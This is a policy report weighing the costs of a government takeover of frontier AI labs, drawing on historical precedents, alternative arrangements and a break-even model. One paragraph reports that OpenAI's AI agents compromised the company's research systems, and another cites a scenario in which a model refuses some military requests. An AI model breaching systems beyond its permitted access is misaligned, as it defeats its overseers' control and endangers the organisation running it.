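In early 1942 the American atomic bomb programme consisted mainly of university research contracts managed by a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. In June President Roosevelt approved a plan for the Army to build the factories that would make the bomb's material.

Colonel James Marshall, the first Army officer in charge, put off buying the main site in Tennessee because the science was still unsettled, and the programme's priority rating was too low to get scarce materials. General Leslie Groves replaced him in September. Within days Groves had approved the land purchase and obtained the right to use the highest priority rating. The handover to the Army had delayed construction by about three months.

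The Army's takeover of the atomic bomb project barely delayed research, because the Army left the scientists where they were. Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago kept its contract and produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on December 2, 1942. The Army did not take over the research contracts until May 1943.

Groves planned to make the scientists at the new weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, into Army officers. Several physicists objected, and one, Robert Bacher, joined only after submitting a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Groves postponed the plan and never carried it out, and the University of California employed the scientists instead.

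People who want a government AI project often invoke this precedent. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons usefully draw attention to the danger of giving a few individuals enormous responsibility, but they can mislead people about how the harm would happen. A president who orders a nuclear strike causes the damage directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model to the public and some of its users later do harm with it. The Manhattan Project had no customers, so Groves also had none to lose during the changeover.

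The history of the bomb project is even less helpful for estimating lost time, because there was little work to interrupt in 1942. The factories in Tennessee and Washington State and the laboratory at Los Alamos didn't exist yet, and no American company was building a bomb of its own. Groves hired firms such as DuPont to build and run new plants, and they kept their other businesses. An AI takeover would start with rival companies that already lead the world, so any pause would immediately delay their progress. The wartime project is good evidence that the government can build something new very quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether the government can take over a working laboratory without slowing it down.

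### Los Alamos after the war

The bomb programme changed hands again on January 1, 1947, when the Army gave it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. By then Los Alamos had already lost most of its wartime staff. Its staff peaked at 3,000 and was approaching a low of about 1,000 by October 1945, according to the history *Los Alamos*. The low may have come somewhat later, because about 1,600 of the staff were soldiers, and many were still waiting to be discharged that autumn.

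Truslow and Smith (1961) write in *Manhattan District History* that technical work came "practically to a standstill" in the months after the war. All eight wartime division heads they list left between November 1945 and February 1946.

People had many reasons to go:

- **Other jobs.** Many of the senior scientists were on leave from universities, which wanted them back and offered higher salaries. Wartime pay rules kept the laboratory from matching those offers until it adopted a new pay scale in February 1946.
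- **Unfinished degrees.** Graduate students had interrupted their studies for the war, and so had many of the soldiers.
- **No clear purpose.** Congress hadn't decided who would control atomic energy. One of the most senior people at Los Alamos thought the laboratory should become a monument, and others wanted it to do only peaceful research.
- **Living conditions.** Housing was poor and the Army ran the town. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks, and residents had to collect water from tank trucks in buckets.

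Norris Bradbury, who became director of Los Alamos in October 1945, rebuilt the staff partly by hiring soldiers as civilians. The laboratory asked the Army to discharge them early if they agreed to stay at least six months. Former staff came back as consultants. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 transition and the birth of the national laboratories*, General Groves expanded research budgets before the handover because he knew he would otherwise lose the scientists.

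Bradbury's most effective measure seems to have been setting a deadline for paid travel home. The laboratory had always paid for departing employees' journeys, so undecided employees lost nothing by waiting. In May 1946 it announced that these payments would end on September 1. Truslow and Smith report that the undecided quickly chose to leave or stay, and the staff stabilised.

The remaining scientists could still supply working bombs. The bombs they provided for two tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the summer of 1946 performed almost exactly like earlier ones of the same type. But the work occupied about 150 people, an eighth of the staff, for nearly nine months, and the division that engineered new weapons almost stopped developing them. The laboratory had chosen the Nagasaki design for Bikini even though a newer one urgently needed testing, and it didn't test improved designs until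 the spring of 1948. An AI lab that lost most of its researchers might likewise keep its existing models running while the next generation fell behind.

If the laboratory did nothing useful for two or three months, then worked at between half and three quarters of its normal pace until September 1946, it would have lost roughly five to eight months of progress. The paces are guesses, since nobody measured output.

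The change of owner caused very little of this. Most people left because the war was over, and while nobody knew what would come next. Congress passed the law creating the Commission in August 1946, and the University of California agreed to keep running the laboratory, so the main questions were settled by the day of the handover. Researchers at an AI lab would have more reason to stay, because their work would be unfinished. But many could afford to leave, and a year of argument in Congress over who would employ them could lead some to do so.

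### Federal airport screeners, 2001 and 2002

When the government took over airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it replaced nearly all the screeners. Before the attacks, the airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. These companies paid low wages and lost staff at an average rate of 105 percent a year, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003).

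On November 19, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal employees in charge of passenger screening. Baggage screening had to follow by the end of 2002. The new agency had 12 employees. Its early estimates of the number of screeners needed started at about 30,000, and later staffing models ranged from 60,000 to 90,000, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005).

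Hiring was far behind schedule by the summer. The agency had hired only 2,475 of a planned 33,000 passenger screeners by July 13, according to GAO (2002), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The agency needed to add about 1,700 a week to meet its November deadline. It met the deadline, and by the end of December it had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners for about 433 airports.

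Hiring so quickly was expensive. The TSA signed a $104 million contract with the company NCS Pearson to recruit 30,000 people, and eventually paid it $741 million. The cost per person hired rose from about $3,500 to $13,200. Pearson had planned to use its own offices, but within a month of signing, the TSA told it to open about 150 temporary centres closer to the airports, apparently without analysing the cost. The TSA also didn't give Pearson a schedule until June 14, and many more applicants failed the tests than expected. Auditors found $298 million of expenses without adequate supporting documents.

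The federal takeover of airport security hardly interrupted passenger screening. The first federal screeners started work in Baltimore on April 30, 2002, according to CBS News, and others replaced the private staff airport by airport. Airports made the change about a month late on average, and the longest delay was 85 days.

An AI lab would be much harder to restaff. A screener needed only about 100 hours of classroom and on-the-job training, and because turnover was high, the private companies had little experience to lose. No recruitment contractor could replace a frontier research team that way. The planning mistakes seem more likely to recur. An agency working to a political deadline may have to commit before it knows how many people it needs, and then pay several times its original estimate.

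### A new operator at Los Alamos, 2006

Los Alamos in 2006 had the staff most like a large AI lab's. It employed about 10,000 people, including scientists with rare skills. But the government already owned Los Alamos and was changing only the organisation that ran it.

The University of California had operated the Los Alamos laboratory since 1943. After a series of security and management failures, the Energy Department announced in 2003 that others could compete for the contract. A new company, Los Alamos National Security, won it and took over on June 1, 2006. The university was a partner in the company, along with the engineering firm Bechtel and two others.

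Some Los Alamos staff began to leave before anyone knew who would win the contract. Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the university's Santa Barbara campus, reported in 2005 that 178 people had declared their retirement that year and another 298 retirements were pending. Together, these would have been 90 percent more than the year before, or about 6 percent of the workforce instead of the usual 3. A laboratory spokesman blamed uncertainty about the contract and the pensions that would come with it. University officials and members of Congress visited to ask staff to wait for the result.

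Pensions remained the main grievance. Employees who joined the new company moved from the university's pension plan to the company's. A union sued over the change and warned of an exodus, according to CWA's *'Brain Drain' at Los Alamos Lab Endangers National Security*. The exodus didn't happen. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) reported that about 95 percent of employees had responded to the new company's job offers by mid-May 2006, though not all of them had necessarily accepted. A later inquiry by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found no rise in turnover among the scientists. One senior researcher told the council that about 4 percent of staff left each year.

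The 2006 changeover at Los Alamos went smoothly. The old operator kept running the laboratory while the new one prepared for about five months, at a cost of roughly $13 million, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). During that time, the new managers inspected the site and found 58 problems that needed fixing, including some in computer security and fire protection. Nobody measured how much research time the preparations took, but if staff spent between a tenth and a fifth of their time on them, the laboratory lost between half a month and a month of research time. When Los Alamos changed operators again in 2018, the transition ran from July to October, according to GAO.

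The lasting costs were much larger:

| Source | Estimated extra cost at Los Alamos |
|---|---|
| DOE Office of Inspector General | $176 million, presumably per year |
| National Research Council | Around $100 million a year |
| Former director Michael Anastasio | $225 million a year for taxes and benefits alone |

Anastasio's figure comes from Gusterson (2012), *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth*. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, but all include costs that the change of operator created. The annual management fee rose from less than $10 million to about $60 million. The new company also had to pay New Mexico $74–91 million a year in taxes from which the university had been exempt (Lucibella and Levine, *It’s a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*). The laboratory's budget of about $2 billion didn't grow to cover this, so managers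 had to cut elsewhere. By 2008, 430 people had accepted an offer to leave and another 140 had left since the previous September, which let the laboratory avoid layoffs.

Observers disagree about what happened to the research. Employees told Lucibella and Levine that science no longer came first and that managers had become afraid of risk. Terry Wallace, a senior manager at Los Alamos, said the government's expectations changed overnight when the new contract began. He said the contract rewarded compliance with federal rules, which covered everything from running conferences to buying bottled water.

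The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) also found that administrative work was taking up more and more of the scientists' time. It attributed the problems to the government's close supervision rather than the change of operator, because it found many of the same problems at Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, which had kept the same operator since 1993.

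Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, had attacked this reasoning when the findings first appeared. He argued that the council used stable turnover to show that the new operators hadn't hurt morale, but accepted anecdotes as proof that government bureaucracy had. He also doubted that turnover was a good measure of morale during a deep recession, when unhappy people had no other jobs to go to. A manager at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, told him that few lights were on at night any more.

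His strongest number comes from Livermore, which moved from the university to a similar company in October 2007. Its scientists published 1,400 peer-reviewed articles in 2005 and 800 in 2010. Over roughly the same period, its workforce fell from about 9,000 to 7,000, so articles per employee fell by about 27 percent. The new contract can't explain all of that decline, because Livermore's federal budget was also $100 million lower in 2008 and most of the scientists it laid off had worked there for 20 years or more. Still, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Miller announces next step* lists the contract's cost among the reasons for the job cuts.

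For an AI project, a lasting slowdown like this would lower the speed factor. Officials could easily miss it if they judged the takeover by its first few months, when nearly everyone had stayed and work was continuing.

### Comparing the lost time

The table gives the delay in each case, including rough guesses where no one kept a count.

| Case | Who stayed | Disruption | Likeness to an AI takeover |
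|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | Nearly all staff and many senior managers | About 0 months | Merged rivals, but their equipment was interchangeable |
| Bomb programme, 1942 | The scientists, on university contracts | About 3 months for construction, almost none for research | Expert staff, but little existing work to interrupt |
| Los Alamos, 1945–47 | About a third | 5–8 months, nearly all from the end of the war | Expert staff with other offers, but their main task was finished |
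| Airport screening, 2001–02 | Few, since the government hired a new workforce | About 1 month behind schedule, with no general halt | Weak, because new staff could learn the job quickly |
| Los Alamos, 2006 | Nearly all | 0.5–1 month, plus a possible lasting slowdown | Expert staff, but the government already owned the laboratory |

The disruptions therefore lasted from zero to eight months, or zero to three excluding the post-war exodus. The smoothest changes left the same people doing the same work, usually for managers who knew the business. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, for example, the companies' own presidents kept running them. It also helped when the old arrangement continued until the new one was ready, as at the airports and at Los Alamos in 2006. A share purchase that left an AI lab's staff, managers and computers in place would have most of these advantages,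 while a plan to merge several labs at a new secure site would have few.

Both later Los Alamos cases also suggest that the risk of losing staff starts before the handover. Scientists left in 1945 and 1946 while Congress debated the laboratory's future, and retirements rose in 2005 while companies prepared their bids. In both cases, departures eased once people knew who would employ them and on what terms. A government that announced a takeover and then spent a year negotiating pay and ownership could lose more researchers during that year than on the day it took control.

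These are only five cases, and they aren't a random sample. They are well documented partly because the organisations survived, and a broader search, especially outside the United States, might well find takeovers that went much worse. Governments also tend to step in when something is already going wrong. The railroads, for example, were so congested in December 1917 that traffic might have improved by the spring under any management.

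The organisations could also tolerate delays that an AI lab couldn't. If federal screeners reached an airport a month late, private screeners were still there, and no foreign competitor gained from the delay. None of the five organisations had to quadruple its equipment every year to keep its position.

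## Could the takeover be arranged to avoid most of these costs?

Supporters of a government project can reply that most of these losses depend on how the government carries out the takeover. A careful government could keep the staff and managers in place, as in the smoothest earlier takeovers, or choose an arrangement short of ownership. It could try to avoid the losses in at least six ways, which differ most in how much of the labs' compute they combine. Most of the expected speed depends on combining that compute.

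### Keeping the staff with a private employer

In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the lab, and a private company or university runs it and employs the staff. The government could buy Anthropic, keep the weights, code and leases, and hire a company made up of Anthropic's managers and researchers to run the lab. The staff would keep the same colleagues and bosses. They also would not be subject to the civil service's pay scale or its rule against hiring most non-citizens.

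Matching private pay would be expensive by government standards but cheap compared with the chips. Anthropic's staff costs, including stock awards, ran at $6.8 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a tenth of its compute commitments for the year starting in October 2026, so cutting pay would be a poor way to save money if it drove away the best researchers.

Stock is harder to replace. The operator could offer cash bonuses that build up over several years and go only to people who stay. A buyout would also make many researchers rich enough to retire. To try to delay their retirement, the government could, for example, offer employees 10 percent more for their shares if they accepted payment over three years and kept working at the lab. Employees other than the founders hold about $93 billion of Anthropic stock, so the premium would cost at most $9.3 billion, though nobody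 knows how many employees would accept.

The government would still have to pay roughly $4 trillion for the three leading labs. It would need a statute to be reasonably safe from an injunction, and probably money from Congress every year. The research might also slow down later. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore complained that administrative work was taking up their time, and contractors ran both labs throughout those years, so a private employer doesn't protect researchers from close government supervision.

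In exchange, the project would keep the whole benefit of pooling. The middle estimate of the speed factor, 1.1–1.3, already includes moderate losses from the new organisation. The government could also own all the chips and let each lab's old team compete for time on them, which would preserve some of the variety that a full merger destroys.

### Taking a small stake

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in federal awards it hadn't yet paid out. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government also owns shares in mining and quantum computing companies, often in return for money that originally came without a requirement to give up shares.

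President Trump's suggestion in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies surprised some of the leading firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for some time. He later suggested that every leading AI company give a 5 percent stake to a public fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Techdirt.

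The labs would lose almost no time under a deal like this. Nobody would change employer, no supplier could claim that control had changed, and companies that had agreed to the deal would have little reason to sue.

A 5 percent stake would also add almost no speed. It wouldn't let the government make OpenAI share its chips with Anthropic, so each lab would have the same compute as before and the speed factor would stay at about 1. OpenAI reportedly offered to give the shares away, so the deal wouldn't bring in money for chips either. If the government instead bought $42.6 billion of new shares, the money would cover most of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. But in the short run, OpenAI would mostly be outbidding other buyers for the same limited supply of chips.

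The Miami Herald reported that a larger role was also under discussion in June, with options including government representatives on company boards and federal funding in exchange for shares. A single government director could learn about a lab's plans early and argue against them, but couldn't order the lab to merge with a competitor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that officials who co-own AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. If they chose badly, even a small stake could slow the field slightly.

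### Controlling the labs without owning them

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the government to gain control gradually. In *Soft Nationalization*, they list 13 sets of measures, each ranging from ordinary regulation to much tighter control. The government could monitor a lab's daily work or manage it directly, limit what the lab trains and whom it sells to, screen its staff, and set its security rules. They think that combinations of these measures would satisfy security concerns in nearly all scenarios, and that the government would take full ownership only as a last resort. They present this as a forecast and don't recommend any of the measures.

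The export controls of June 2026 are the clearest example so far. The Commerce Department imposed them through a letter to a single company, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of export law. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the government allowed a limited release of one model about two weeks after Anthropic withdrew both, then dropped the controls a few days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises these reversals, which make it hard for a lab to plan.

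The loss to research was probably small. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the median researcher in OpenAI's internal survey would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their AI coding agents. If losing the agents is as bad as losing 40 percent of the staff, the speed factor formula gives a pace of about 83 percent of normal, which would set a lab back by about three days over eighteen days. Anthropic presumably lost less, because the order shut out only its foreign employees, who could still use older models.

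OpenAI's experience that summer also suggests that labs can work around narrow restrictions. On July 20 the company discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it began requiring researchers to run its new model, Astra, in more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning it tracked, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell a further 59 percent in the following week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and could adjust them quickly, so rules from Washington might do more harm. Experiments on a weaker model may also teach researchers less. Still, most of the computing power stayed in use, which it wouldn't if the government halted the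 whole lab.

Heavier pressure has greater drawbacks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic included a threat that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* says would effectively have let the Pentagon commandeer Claude. The dispute was still in the courts after nine months.

Soft nationalization therefore avoids the purchase price and most of the dead time, but it doesn't pool chips by itself. If the rules slow the labs by 0–10%, the speed factor would be 0.9–1.0. People who want a takeover for security might accept that, but those who want one for speed would gain nothing.

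### Taking the computers and leaving the companies

The government could instead take control of the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act might allow this. If the government used its priority and allocation powers to take enough of the computing supply, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the project would have a monopoly without owning a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

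In practice, the government would order Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers to serve the project first. The labs would lose capacity as the government's orders displaced theirs. One lab's team could run the project under contract, and researchers elsewhere could join it or manage with whatever chips were left. Hallard thinks a government could reassign existing computers within weeks if the lab receiving them can make them work, while new chip orders would take months or years. Making them work could be difficult if, for example, OpenAI's engineers had to use Anthropic's mix of chips without Anthropic's software.

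The government would rent the chips instead of buying the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 4.25 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many at $2.60 an hour each would cost about $97 billion a year. The labs have far more now, but the rent would still be small compared with $4 trillion. Under the *Omnia* ruling, a lab whose supplier had to turn it away might get no compensation.

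Investors would see the government destroy much of a lab's value without paying for it, and they would demand a high return before funding another one. Cloud companies might also hesitate to build data centres, though less so if the government paid market rents. A compute monopoly is therefore cheap for the Treasury but could reduce the supply of chips a year or two later.

A monopoly on large training runs would also be easier to evade than it sounds. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a government might ban private runs above the same threshold. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. A company could do such a run in about a month on 100,000 H100s. To keep its lead, the project would also have to control the chips used for experiments, which means nearly all large clusters.

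*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gentler way to use the same power. Companies that joined a partnership led by the United States and its allies would get access to advanced chips. The partners would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and only then absorb the remaining private efforts. Existing labs could keep working while the pilot was tested, which should avoid most of the lost time. However, Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build, and says the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute.

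If the courts allowed the full monopoly and one experienced team ran the project, it would pool as much compute as buying the three labs would, and the speed factor would be the same, 1.1–1.3. If the courts didn't allow it, the government would have interrupted the other labs' training runs for nothing.

### Waiting for the labs to fail

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the markets reject them. They published the idea in The Guardian and on Schneier's website in August 2026, when investors were worried about the labs' profits.

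A collapse would lower the price because the government owes market value on the day it takes the property. If Anthropic's shares lost 95 percent of their first-day value, buying them all would cost about $88 billion instead of $1.75 trillion. Shareholders would already have lost the other $1.66 trillion, and the government wouldn't owe them for it unless they could prove that the government had caused the crash. The purchase would also frighten other investors less, because they would see the government buying a failed AI company rather than taking a healthy one at a discount.

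Bankruptcy would also help with the leases. American law lets a bankrupt company drop contracts it no longer wants, and the other side has to claim its losses along with the other creditors. The government could keep the computers it needed, probably at lower rents, and abandon much of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments. The cloud companies would take that loss and probably build less afterwards.

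The plan does less to keep the staff. Schneier and Sanders say that employees who dislike civil service pay can go elsewhere, if any remaining private labs can afford to pay more. That position is more reasonable after a crash than it would be today, because stock awards would be nearly worthless and the average Anthropic employee would be comparing about $450,000 in cash and benefits with a salary of just under $200,000. But Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could probably still outbid the government for the researchers they most wanted.

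Civil service pay would save at most about $1.3 billion a year across Anthropic's 5,300 employees. If a fifth of the researchers left over the pay cut and the lab never replaced them, overall progress would slow by about 8 percent. At a lab that spends $70 billion a year on compute, that is like wasting $5.6 billion. Even if the lab had only half as much compute after the crash, the loss would still exceed the savings. Schneier and Sanders could avoid this problem by employing staff through contractors, as most of the national laboratories they admire do.

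Some researchers would have left by the time of the bankruptcy anyway. In Hallard's scenario, people who disagree with the company's direction leave first, and those who joined for the money follow when their shares lose value. A government that waited until then might buy a lab whose best teams had already broken up.

Schneier and Sanders aren't trying to build AI faster, and their plan to run the data centres as utilities with local or regional owners would divide compute that a project built for speed would combine. A government that bought both labs and kept the chips together would have about 1.6 times OpenAI's compute. With moderate organisational losses, that gives a speed factor of 0.9–1.1. The government would also have to wait for a crash that might never come. By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares were trading well above their offer price.

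### Waiting for AI to do the research

The best argument for waiting is in Hallard's own essay. Researchers' freedom to leave is the labs' main protection against coercion, but the labs are trying to automate the work those researchers do. Hallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second is much more like a defence contractor, which the government has decades of experience managing. It can replace executives, put its own people on the board and threaten managers with personal liability. Hallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely long-run outcome.

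EconoTimes reports, citing OpenAI figures from November 2026, that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

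The success rates for different kinds of work matter more for a takeover. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, which would help a government keep a run going after some engineers resigned. But they succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A project that lost the engineers who write this code could have trouble keeping its customers, and the agents its own researchers use depend on the same kind of code.

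People also still make the important decisions. In September, OpenAI reported that its staff set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. So automation could make the last few researchers more powerful, as Hallard also suggests. If a lab needed only 50 people, losing ten of them could be a disaster. But the government could pay each of the 50 $10 million a year for a total of $500 million, less than a tenth of Anthropic's current staff costs.

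Waiting would also make pooling more valuable. At present, merging the labs' chips lets researchers run more experiments but doesn't add researchers. If agents did all the research, the extra chips could also run more agents, which would add labour. With 2.5 times the leading lab's compute, both compute and labour in the speed factor formula would be 2.5, and the factor would rise from 1.1–1.3 to about 1.6–1.9. Applying a formula based on human research to agents is a large extrapolation, but the direction seems right.

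Waiting would lose a modest amount of time at first. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months after December 2026. A project that started immediately with a speed factor of 1.2 would gain three months of progress over that period, minus any dead time.

Several things could still go wrong:

- If automation succeeds, the labs will probably be worth more, and the government will owe their owners more.
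- Investors who expected a takeover in 2028 would demand higher returns well before then, so the government would have to keep its intentions vague.
- Officials might not recognise the right moment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.
- The models might refuse some of the work. In Hallard's scenario, the military gets access to Claude and finds that its training makes it reject certain requests. A government would then need people who could retrain it, and some of them might have left over exactly that issue.

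Hallard also doubts that politicians would wait. A crisis with China or a serious accident could force a decision while the labs still depended on several hundred people.

### Why gentler arrangements pool less compute

Small stakes and soft rules avoid most of the costs because they change little and leave each company in charge of its own chips. For the same reason, they can't deliver the speed. A government that wants more has to order companies to hand over compute, which brings back the lawsuits, resignations and worried investors.

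A voluntary joint project runs into the same problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have 2.5 times as much compute as the largest lab, so if each contributed a quarter of its compute, the project would get only about 0.6 times as much as that lab has alone. To match that lab, each would have to contribute 40 percent, and close competitors would be unlikely to give up that much unless forced to.

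A contractor-operated laboratory partly avoids this trade-off, because the government can treat the staff gently while taking full control of the chips. However, it is the most expensive option available today. Waiting for automation might also avoid the trade-off, but only by delaying the takeover.

The table gives each arrangement's compute as a multiple of the leading private lab's. The speed factors leave out dead time and depend heavily on guesses about how well the government would manage the work.

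| Arrangement | Costs it mostly avoids | Costs that remain | Compute | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory with private pay | Resignations over pay, exclusion of foreign staff | Full purchase price, yearly funding from Congress, close supervision | 2.5 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Minority stakes | Nearly all | A small loss for shareholders | 1 | About 1 |
| Soft nationalization | Purchase price, change of employer | Short interruptions, lawsuits, staff whom the rules shut out | 1 | 0.9–1.0 |
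| Compute monopoly | Purchase price | Lawsuits, halted training runs at other labs, lost investment | 2.5 | 1.1–1.3 if courts allow it |
| Purchase after market failure | Most of the purchase price, most lawsuits | Researchers who left during the collapse, fewer new data centres | 1.6 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Waiting for automated research | Most of the harm from resignations | Probably a higher purchase price, a late start | 1, later 2.5 | 1, later perhaps 1.6–1.9 |

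## How long would a faster government project need to make up the lost time?

Even if a government project pooled the labs' compute, it would start behind where the private labs would have been without the changeover. It would get ahead only if it then moved fast enough to make up the lost months. A simple model shows how the lost months and the extra speed interact. The model is this report's own arithmetic for comparing assumptions, not a published forecast.

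### The break-even model

Suppose that the private labs, left alone, would make one month of progress every month. The project stops for D months and then makes r months of progress every month. After t months, counted from the day of the takeover:

private labs' progress = t

project's progress = r × (t − D)

The two are equal when:

t = rD ÷ (r − 1)

The project restarts D months behind and gains r − 1 months on the private labs every month. If r is 1 or less, it never catches up.

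A project that loses six months and then works 25 percent faster catches up after 1.25 × 6 ÷ 0.25 = 30 months, including 24 months of work at the higher speed. A project that loses three months and then works 50 percent faster catches up after 1.5 × 3 ÷ 0.5 = 9 months.

Catching up is only useful if it happens before the goal that the government cares about. If the private labs would reach that goal in G months, the project would reach it in D + G ÷ r months. The takeover therefore saves time only if:

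D < G × (1 − 1/r)

If the private labs would take two years to reach a goal, the project with r = 1.25 can lose up to 4.8 months and still reach it no later than they would. If it loses six months, it arrives about five weeks late. The project with r = 1.5 can lose up to eight months, so if it loses only three, it arrives five months early.

A real changeover would probably slow the work more often than stop it. At r = 1.25, a lab that works at half pace for four months catches up after 12 months, while one that stops for two months catches up after 10 months, a difference small enough to ignore here.

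### Adding staff losses

The project would also lose researchers. A common simplification lets research output vary with the square root of compute times the square root of researchers:

r = √(compute × researchers)

Both inputs are expressed as multiples of what the leading private lab would have had. If the project doubles the compute and loses 30 percent of the researchers, r is √(2 × 0.7), or about 1.18. With three months of dead time, the project needs about 19 months to catch up. If it keeps all the researchers, r is about 1.41 and it needs about 10 months. If it loses half of them, r is 1, because the loss cancels out the doubled compute, and the project stays three months behind permanently.

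The formula used for the earlier ranges of r gives a slightly lower value, because it treats training compute as a separate source of progress. With the same inputs, r is about 1.14 and the wait is 25 months, before accounting for any slowdown from bureaucracy.

The project takes those 19 months to catch up if nobody ever replaces the people who left. If equally good replacements are fully productive six months after the restart, it catches up after about 14 months, the same as if it had kept all its staff and stood idle for one extra month. A temporary shortage therefore counts toward D, while a lasting one lowers r and sets the project back further the longer it runs.

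Rules that apply to every new model also lower r. Lifland estimates that the proposed 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and a more distant goal, the automation of nearly all white-collar work, by three and a half to five months.

### Can more chips replace researchers?

The square-root formula assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight, and that a lab can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Economists call the measure of how easily one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution, and in this formula it equals 1. Inputs replace each other fairly well when the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either one limits output when it is below 1.

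In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs used far more compute per employee. That gave an elasticity of 2.58, so chips looked like a good substitute for people.

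They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew quickly, so each experiment took more compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra chips are useless without extra researchers. It would also create a conflict inside a government project between training a bigger flagship model and running more experiments, because realistic experiments have to grow with the model. A project that doubled both its research compute and its largest training run could run no more of these experiments than before.

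The table applies both estimates to a project with doubled compute and three months of dead time. Every row except the one based on spending assumes that compute and researchers matter equally at the start.

| Assumption | r, 30% of researchers lost | Months to catch up | r, half of researchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy substitution (elasticity 2.58) | 1.29 | 13–14 | 1.15 |
| Square roots (elasticity 1) | 1.18 | 19 | 1.00 |
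| Weights based on spending (elasticity 1) | 1.41 | 10 | 1.26 |
| No substitution (elasticity 0) | 0.70 | Never | 0.50 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The weights based on spending come from this estimate. In a standard economic model, a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to its exponent, so researchers would have an exponent of one third and compute two thirds. The salary estimate dates from 2024, and compute's weight may be higher now. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute and infrastructure as on staff, though much of that compute served customers.

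None of these rows deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. Their headcounts included sales and office staff, and they assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the true ratio was constant, its size wouldn't affect the results, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

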